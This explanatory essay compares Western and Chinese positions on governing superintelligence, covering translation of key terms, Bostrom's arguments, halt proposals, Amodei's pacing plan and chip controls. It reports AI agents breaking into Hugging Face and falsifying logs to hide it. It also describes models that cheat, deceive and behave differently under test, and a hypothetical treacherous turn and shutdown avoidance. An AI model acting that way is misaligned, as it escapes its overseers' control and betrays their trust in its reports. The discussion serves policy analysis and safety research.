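# Western and Chinese views on governing superintelligence

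## What superintelligence means, and who speaks for whom

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but a growing number of companies say they intend to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI and Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China among them.

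Officials, scientists and executives in China and the West disagree about whether people could control a superintelligence, whether the first country to build one would dominate the rest, and who should write the rules. Their nationality is a poor guide to their views. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning, in a paper, that unchecked AI could end in human extinction. The following summer Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, told a Shanghai conference that even human-level AI was a distant possibility (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*).

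### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. An example would be a single system that could work as a tax adviser, a programmer or a translator about as well as people in those jobs. Most writers treat AGI as the stage before superintelligence, which would outperform every human in fields such as drug design, military planning and AI research by as much as chess programs already do at chess. Some specialists define superintelligence as a system that surpasses the brightest individuals in every field, while others define it as one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity, so two people who give different dates for superintelligence may be forecasting different things.

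Many of those who expect AGI soon also expect superintelligence soon after it. According to Amadori and colleagues, they reason that AI systems will at some point do most of the research that improves AI. Progress would then no longer depend on how fast human researchers can work, and each better system would help develop the next one faster. This is a conjecture, and much of the later disagreement depends on whether people accept it.

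Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. If a hospital tells a system to shorten its waiting list and the system deletes names from the list, the system is misaligned, because it has followed the instruction without doing what the hospital wanted. The control problem is how people could keep a system more capable than themselves doing what they intend, and keep the ability to stop it. Hospital staff who notice the missing names can switch off an ordinary program, but a system far cleverer than the staff might anticipate this and copy itself to another computer first.

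Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could happen suddenly, through one system that had seemed cooperative, or slowly, as people hand over more and more economic and political functions to AI.

In late 2026 the United States was ahead of China in AI, but nobody could say with much confidence by how much. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that the United States kept an advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. This is one analyst's judgement, and VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported it without a figure in months or test scores. A small-scale loss of control had already happened in July 2026, when nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person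 approving each step) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. The agents then tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These agents were not superintelligent, but Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that unauthorised access of this kind would be a likely reason for Washington and Beijing to warn each other.

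### Three Chinese words

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is easy to translate. People also use it for a skidding car. *Anquan* (安全) is much harder because it means both safety and security. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes the two with a contrast borrowed from two British and American engineers: safety concerns the harm a system may do to the world around it, and security concerns the harm that threats in the world may do to the system. A self-driving car has a safety problem if its cameras miss a pedestrian in fog, and a security problem if an attacker tampers with its software.

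In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to mark a turn towards national security and criminal misuse. In the standard Chinese translation, the two names are identical. Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, wants engineers to use a different word, *anbao* (安保), for security, but he accepts that China's cybersecurity and data security laws have already established the older usage.

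Policy documents use *anquan* even more broadly. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes Chinese officials who worry about "unhealthy" or "illegal" information and an influential minority of scholars who worry about human survival. Both groups can call their subject *anquan*. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of word networks in policy texts, equates the Chinese term with keeping social order, in contrast to an American emphasis on technical robustness and a European one on product safety. This may well be right for most of the texts, but counting which words occur together cannot establish what *anquan* means in a particular sentence, and some of the most important sentences use it differently.

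In July 2024, Communist Party leaders met at the Third Plenum to set economic and social policy for the coming years. Their decision contains the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which the party's own English version translates as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." In the official English, the aim is safe AI and the means is a rather mild "oversight". In Sheehan's version, the party is calling for a regulatory system, and the reader has to infer its purpose. The word 安全, translated as "safety" in both versions, can also mean "security", so the clause could be about keeping hackers away from AI models, or about protecting the state from what the models produce.

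The surrounding text narrows the choice. The clause appears in a subsection on public security governance, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological risks, and the document covers generative AI content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. It is less clear which threats they meant, because the party's official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", whereas an opinion article in the *People's Daily* discussed the risks of the most capable large models.

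English speakers also use "safety" and "security" inconsistently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that the International AI Safety Report counts deliberate misuse as a safety issue, which many engineers would call a security issue. Translators can add to the confusion. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) presents a paper as an "AI Security White Paper", but the paper starts from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English readers would associate with safety.

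The third word, *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), is the most likely to mislead a reader who has the control problem in mind. It has at least three uses.

- A controllable system may be one that works reliably and stays within limits. The *People's Daily* article used it this way when it called for technology to make general-purpose large models safe and controllable.
- It may be one that the authorities can supervise politically. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes this reading central to its account of the standards issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.
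- It may be one that does not depend on foreigners. The set phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", refers to technology that another country cannot cut off.

For years senior Chinese leaders have called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judges from the context that they mostly meant national security and sovereign control. The phrase "under human control" is better evidence of concern about AI itself, because it refers specifically to humans controlling AI.

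### Washington's new name for AI

American official language acquired a similar problem on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The first section of the executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), presents the change as recognition of how far the technology has come. The third section, reprinted in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives SI the same meaning that American law already gives AI. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, which would include an email spam filter.

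So an official American statement about SI may not be about superintelligence in the older sense. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) predicted this confusion as soon as Trump had signed the order. VOA, for instance, now calls Hugging Face, a website full of ordinary models, "the SI platform Hugging Face". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should not create new international structures that might hold SI back. He was speaking about AI in general, covering economic growth, cybersecurity and the promotion of American products, rather than superintelligence in particular. Accounts of the September summit also need careful reading, because the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on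 the new term, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

A reader can usually test such a sentence by putting "AI" back in. The spelling also helps a little, because researchers write "superintelligence" as one word.

The term's meaning may still change. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, though only Congress can enact one. Late that month Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge in court.

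### How much weight a speaker carries

Even a clear phrase carries more authority from some speakers than from others. In 2021 an expert committee of China's Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to remain "always under human control". The document was soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative, and Sheehan takes this to mean that the top of the party had endorsed the principle.

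Leaders' speeches and party decisions are therefore the best guide to what Chinese officials will have to take seriously, though they are short and rarely explain how officials should act on them. Analysts look for new phrases in them. At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke of a "gray rhino" (an obvious danger that people neglect) and of "disorderly competition". The newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* noted that no Chinese leader had applied either phrase to international AI competition before, and took this as a sign of rising concern. That reading is reasonable, but the speech also suited China's standing complaint about American export controls, and the words alone don't show whether Ding's main purpose was to express concern or to press that complaint.

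Ministry documents contain the detail. Some are binding, such as the internet regulator's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, while others are technical standards or drafts that may change. In 2024 a standards committee told providers of generative AI to pay attention to long-term risks, but the first draft of the more authoritative national standard that followed left those risks out. Regulators, academics and companies worked together on China's AI safety framework, so the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats it as a technical reference and a possible basis for later policy. State media are closer to the leadership, and the *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee. An article there shows that a view is acceptable, but not that the government will act on it.

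China's senior scientists have no power to make rules, but officials consult them, and they fill the government's advisory bodies. Sheehan thinks they have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts. A second Carnegie Endowment (2025) study calls Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the State Council adviser Xue Lan "policy entrepreneurs", which seems about right, since they have access to the state and are trying to influence it. Some Western readers suspect that such figures say alarming things only to foreigners, in order to slow American companies down. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* addresses that suspicion by relying on speeches that were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. Whatever the speakers' motives, those speeches have shaped opinion inside China.

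The main danger with think-tank and university scholars is reading too much into what they write. English translations put very different authors side by side. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, discusses a set that includes a vice minister's remarks, a report of a State Council meeting, a white paper from a ministry's research institute, and an article by a journalism professor and a master's student. The article says the most about American hegemony, though it has the least authority as a statement of the government's views. Scholars' writing does show which arguments are circulating, and sometimes which ideas are gaining influence, as when a scholar at Tongji University proposed treating existential risk from AI as a matter of national security.

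Chinese companies say comparatively little. According to Sheehan, their executives are less eager and less able than American ones to shape public debate. The companies had also published little safety research as of 2024. Reports such as the one on Alibaba's safety measures, summarised in *AI Safety in China #20*, are useful evidence of what a firm does to its own models but weak evidence of national policy.

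In the United States the order is nearly reversed, and company executives often dominate. They know their unreleased systems better than any outsider does, but they also have products to sell and money to raise, so it helps to consider the audience for each statement. In a pitch document cited by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's prospectus for a stock market listing included "existential risk to humanity" among its risk factors. A prospectus is a legal document, so this admission has more serious consequences for the company than a remark in an interview, although companies also list remote dangers there to protect themselves from lawsuits.

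Western academics such as Bengio have less of a commercial stake and can explain how a system might fail, but they do not speak for governments, and they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might come. Campaigners state their aims openly and choose evidence that supports them. Andrea Miotti, who wrote *The three main doctrines* with three others, founded ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. Its collection of quotations is still useful because readers can check each quotation at its source.

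Western governments publish a great deal, and the form of their statements matters more than the speaker's rank. For example, on 8 October 2026 Trump posted that the White House regarded anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". But *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that his order renaming AI places no duty on private parties and carries no penalty, and the statutes still use "artificial intelligence".

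## The case for not building superintelligence until it can be controlled

The best-known version of this case comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a wide public, but he had begun the argument in a paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued there that a superintelligence might become unstoppable because of its intellect and the technologies it could develop. Its designers would choose its goals, so they would have to get those right before building it. People who accept this reasoning disagree about what should follow, with proposals ranging from a worldwide halt to a short pause just before release.

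### Bostrom's argument

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the two ideas the book relies on. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligence might therefore care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi.

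Bostrom disputes the common objection that a truly intelligent being would work out what is right and do it. He argues that even if moral facts exist and would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack what it needs to understand them. He put the point more simply in a September 2026 interview for NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware*, saying that a clever psychopath may have read all the philosophy and still not care about what is good.

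The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals. A system that calculates pi will produce more digits if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal and if it has more computers. Even without fearing death, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't calculate anything once it is switched off. The problem remains even if the goal is modest. A system told to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check, again and again, that it had really made 32. Bostrom allows that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for a system that lacks the technology to do it efficiently, or that faces rivals of similar power.

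The last step in the argument is that a system may cooperate with people because cooperation is currently the best way to reach its goal. If it comes to expect more digits of pi from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour will change at once. In the 2014 book Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". A weak system that behaves well may therefore have the goals that people intended, or it may have other goals and not yet be strong enough to pursue them openly.

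The orthogonality thesis alone does not show that nobody should build superintelligence yet. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, and Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Neither claim shows that a company is likely to build such an agent. The thesis implies that we can't assume an intelligent system will have good values, and instrumental convergence explains why a wrong goal would be dangerous rather than merely odd. The case for waiting also depends on two practical claims, that developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend, and that they could not detect the failure before the system was too powerful to correct. Researchers had almost nothing to test these claims on in 2012, but now they do.

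### Evidence from the systems that exist

Critics often object that Bostrom imagined the wrong kind of machine. In 2012 he thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that calculates pi than one that values human welfare. Companies now train models on enormous quantities of human writing and then reward the answers that people prefer, so nobody writes down a single goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, points out that his defence of orthogonality assumes it is possible for a system to have final goals that are stable and override everything else. A chatbot whose behaviour shifts with the wording of a request may have no such goals.

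In an interview for Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, Bostrom conceded that developments were in some ways better than people might have feared, because systems close to human level use natural language and understand human concepts. But he added that alignment was still far from solved and that the risk remained considerable.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, thinks that training makes matters worse. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) introduces his view that AI systems are "grown" rather than "crafted", and that they emerge from training with alien drives. The usual analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but it left us with a liking for sex and sugar rather than a wish for descendants, and we later invented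 contraception and sweeteners. Training may likewise leave a system with drives that matched its developers' aims only during training. The analogy is weak in one respect, because developers can examine the result and try again, which is impossible in natural selection, so a lot depends on how well their corrections work.

The most direct evidence on this comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This behaviour is less extreme than that of a machine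 that cares only about pi, but developers did not intend it. The cleverer cheating shows that correction can fail, though not how often it would fail in a much more capable system.

Christiano also thinks that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. A sceptic could fairly answer that the theory depends most on those two traits. Bostrom told NDTV that some agents gave up a high score, and in effect their own survival, to gain information for the group. That is hard to reconcile with a machine that clings to its own existence, but it does fit his 2012 paper, which says that software able to copy itself need not value any particular copy. It fits less well with the idea that each agent simply pursues its own score.

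Evidence from today's systems may not carry over to superintelligence. Sceptics of the alarming cases argue that a model that cheats on a coding test is very different from one that seizes power, but the same caution applies equally to the reassuring cases. Bostrom told NDTV that models can often tell a test from real use, reason about the difference in their written working, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Where that happens, a good test result is weak evidence of how a model will behave after release. According to Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, believes that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that they lack compelling evidence that the plans will survive the step from human-level to superhuman systems. Irving would slow down now because a serious failure may be irreversible. Someone who thought that failures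 could be repaired might accept all his observations and still continue building.

Other critics doubt that AI will improve too fast for people to correct it. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, recalls that physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They could settle the question by calculation because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI improves itself, and the dispute was still open when Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarised it in November 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of AI research and that each further gain is harder to achieve than the last. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data, much of which outsiders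 cannot check, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress there. If Naam is right, people will have longer to find and fix failures. That matters a great deal, but slow progress could still end in a system they can't control.

### A halt, a delay, or evidence first

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares runs, draw the most drastic conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they treat superintelligence built with anything like present methods as almost certain doom. Bostrom (2026) reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they want a treaty with no end date, under which nations would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest that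 genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition.

Their near-certainty goes well beyond the evidence. Christiano, who has examined the recent record as closely as anyone, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build as fast and as easily as they can, and even that figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell want developers to show that a system is safe before they build it. Hinton and Bengio did much of the early work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. All three signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. In practice, this would stop development today.

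Russell, Bengio and Hinton emphasise different things. Russell, who has compared the race for AGI to Russian roulette, draws on ordinary engineering. The operator of a nuclear power station has to show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely before switching the station on, and Russell thinks AI developers should meet a similar standard. He also proposes designing machines that remain unsure what people want and therefore defer to them. Bengio doubts that companies should be building systems that act on their own at all, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Hinton has concentrated on warning politicians. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports his estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and his warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. His estimate is far lower than Yudkowsky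 and Soares's, so people can support waiting without being as pessimistic as those two.

A demand for safety first requires some idea of what would count as evidence of safety. A dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough not to, a possibility known as the treacherous turn. If so, no amount of good behaviour in weaker systems could meet the standard. Developers would need other evidence, such as a demonstration in advance that a design is safe or a way of reading a system's goals from its internal workings. Without such evidence, the demand would amount to an indefinite ban.

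Others would settle for more time. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Irving would start with temporary pauses around especially dangerous training runs, then move to longer ones agreed between countries. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before*, he thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to slow development substantially. Christiano wants to slow development now so that governments and companies can build the security and oversight they would need to slow it more sharply later.

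### Bostrom's present view

Bostrom now partly disagrees with the people his book persuaded. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. Refusing to build it could therefore also let people die who might have been saved.

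His simplest calculation shows how much weight he gives to that cost. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, then building it raises average life expectancy whenever

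(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a best wait of a little over nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would then cut the risk by only about two percentage points, while ordinary causes would kill about 2.5% of the people waiting that year. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is about eight months.

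Few governments would knowingly accept a 19% chance of killing everyone. The result also depends heavily on Bostrom's choice to count only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss than a delay, and he notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could then be worthwhile. He says the paper leaves out important factors and supports no particular policy. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, still reads it as a case for acceleration, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

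The paper's practical advice is more cautious than the 97% figure suggests. Bostrom would move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause before full deployment, for months or perhaps a few years, because researchers learn most once they have the actual system to study. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as coming too early, driving the work into secret military programmes, or becoming a permanent ban. These are serious objections to a badly designed halt. But his model of safety testing assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its real risk, so a dangerous system never passes by hiding what it would do. The late pause is most valuable if that assumption holds, and the treacherous turn, which he described in earlier work, is a reason to doubt it.

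### Alexandr Wang's essay

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expressed a similar doubt about control while leading Superintelligence Labs, the company's effort to build superintelligence. In "Superintelligence is Arriving", an essay posted on X on 22 November 2026, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps improving itself without limits. He found it equally hard to imagine control over a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

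Wang's reasoning emphasises speed and the size of the gap between people and AI, and has little to do with pi-calculating machines. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*. Wang argues that AI will soon automate AI research too, since it is much less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, and will then improve itself. This conclusion is too quick because AI research, unlike a proof, depends on costly experiments, and Wang himself lists experimentation among the remaining gaps.

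Wang does not ask anyone to stop. He criticises colleagues who assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only problem, and he rejects any "handover" of society to AI. He believes a good outcome is possible if the whole industry departs from its "default path", but does not say whether Meta is on that path. The next day, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he praised Meta for delaying its Muse model. He also endorsed Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improvement. That would slow the process he fears, but serving customers is also how Meta makes its money. His admission about control is more telling because it does not help Meta sell superintelligence.

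Some politicians went further than he had. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, welcomed the growing opposition to a handover but pointed out that opposing one is not a plan. He argues that once a superintelligence exists, even an aligned one, people will face strong pressure to let it take over, and every known alternative will look worse in some way. He thinks anyone without a good answer to this should not be trying to build a superintelligence.

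## The case for a lead by the United States and its allies

A halt to superintelligence development would have to bind China as well as the United States. Many people in Washington and in American AI companies see the same dangers as supporters of a halt, but doubt that it would bind China. They instead want the United States and its allies to build superintelligence first, with a large enough lead to do it carefully.

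The argument for a lead has four parts. Superintelligence may come within a few years, and whoever has it first will gain great power. An authoritarian state must therefore not be first. A lead also allows safety work that nobody would have time for in a close race. Without the last part, the argument would favour going as fast as possible, which is roughly how Donald Trump uses it.

### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

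Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He compared the language models of 2019 to preschool children and those of 2023 to bright secondary-school pupils. Each year, companies were using about three times as much computing power, and better algorithms were making that power about three times as effective. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 if these trends continued. Companies could then run millions of copies of it as AI researchers, which might do ten years' work on algorithms in one year.

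Aschenbrenner illustrated the military value of a lead in AI with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed thousands of Iraqi tanks and lost a few dozen of its own. He estimated that the coalition's technology was 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If superintelligent researchers could do decades of military research in a few years, a country only a year or two behind in AI might be as outmatched as Iraq was.

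He also argued that a longer lead would leave more time for safety work. If the United States were only one or two months ahead, it would have to rush through the most dangerous period, but with a lead of one or two years it could use some of that time for extra alignment work while AI was improving fastest. He wanted Washington to then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology.

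The Gulf War comparison leaves out the steps between designing weapons and producing them. Iraq faced weapons that American factories had already produced in quantity, whereas a superintelligence would at first produce only designs. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a small advantage in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and minerals matter too. A defender could answer that cyberweapons need no factories. Bauschard's harder question is why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make everything else unimportant.

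### Amodei's earlier essays

Four months after Aschenbrenner's work appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. It is mostly about the benefits of AI, but it also proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and share the benefits with countries that joined. In a January 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked the incoming administration for strong export controls. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027.

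Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American performance at lower cost, and some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei thought the controls had become even more important. He reasoned that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, that lead might become a lasting one.

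In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei explained his concern about which country leads. He described a government that uses AI to watch everyone, produce propaganda and command swarms of armed drones, and he thought the Chinese people themselves were the most likely to suffer from it. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, made a more practical argument in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Chinese technology companies already sell cloud and cybersecurity services to the country's security agencies, and he sees no reason why they would not supply advanced AI as well. American companies also supply their own armed forces, so this argument depends on a judgement about how each government would use the power, and whether courts, elections and a free press would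 restrain it.

### Slowing down within the lead

Those essays were mostly about getting ahead. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must also slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His first reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. His second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

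He had rejected earlier calls for a pause because he thought researchers would have had little to do with the time, and that studying alignment in 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, which gives researchers something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He would let companies keep training models in the meantime.

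His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside specialists, such as METR's, the same kind of access that its employees have. They would check how it trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
- **Coordination among companies in democracies.** The companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Agreements between competitors can run into competition law, and Amodei accepts that some of this would need government support. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to begin voluntarily, since laws take time.
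- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. This part of the plan supports the rest, because a company is unlikely to slow down based on a rival's promise that it can't check.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He suggests starting with narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on certain dangerous uses, then moving to tests for acute risks, a global standards body, and finally limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. A general agreement to slow AI down would be much harder, because a country that broke it could gain so much. He therefore wants any deal either to include strong verification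 or to be narrow enough that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage.

How much time the plan can gain therefore depends on the size of the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The article adds two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. The resulting nine months is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. He expects chip controls and better security to widen the gap over the next three to five years, but the swarm he fears could arrive within one year.

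The same article suggests that a delay by American companies might not shrink their lead much, because some of China's progress comes from following close behind them. One way Chinese companies do this is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The think tank IFP calculates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but estimates that distillation removes about half of it. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

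If this is right, a slowdown would use up less of the lead than Amodei's limit suggests, and the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty. But the evidence on distillation is thin, and holding back a release does not slow a company's internal work. Slowing that work would require limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research, and ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up a good part of the lead, though probably not all.

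*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

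### How chip controls protect the lead

Ideas and software are easy to copy, but very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies machines that TSMC needs. Washington can compel Nvidia and has considerable influence over TSMC and ASML. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic cited an analysis that put the computing capacity of Huawei, China's main chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

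The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first of the current controls in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation. Those rules limited how fast a chip could exchange data with others, and Nvidia responded by making versions for China that stayed just below the limit. A year later, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, BIS switched to a measure of processing power relative to a chip's size. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch buyers who were reselling chips to China.

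Chinese companies could still rent access to chips they could not buy. A company in Shenzhen might train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that providing computing power in this way was not an export. Anthropic complained in a 2026 policy paper that an authoritarian victory achieved through such access would have come "on the back of American compute".

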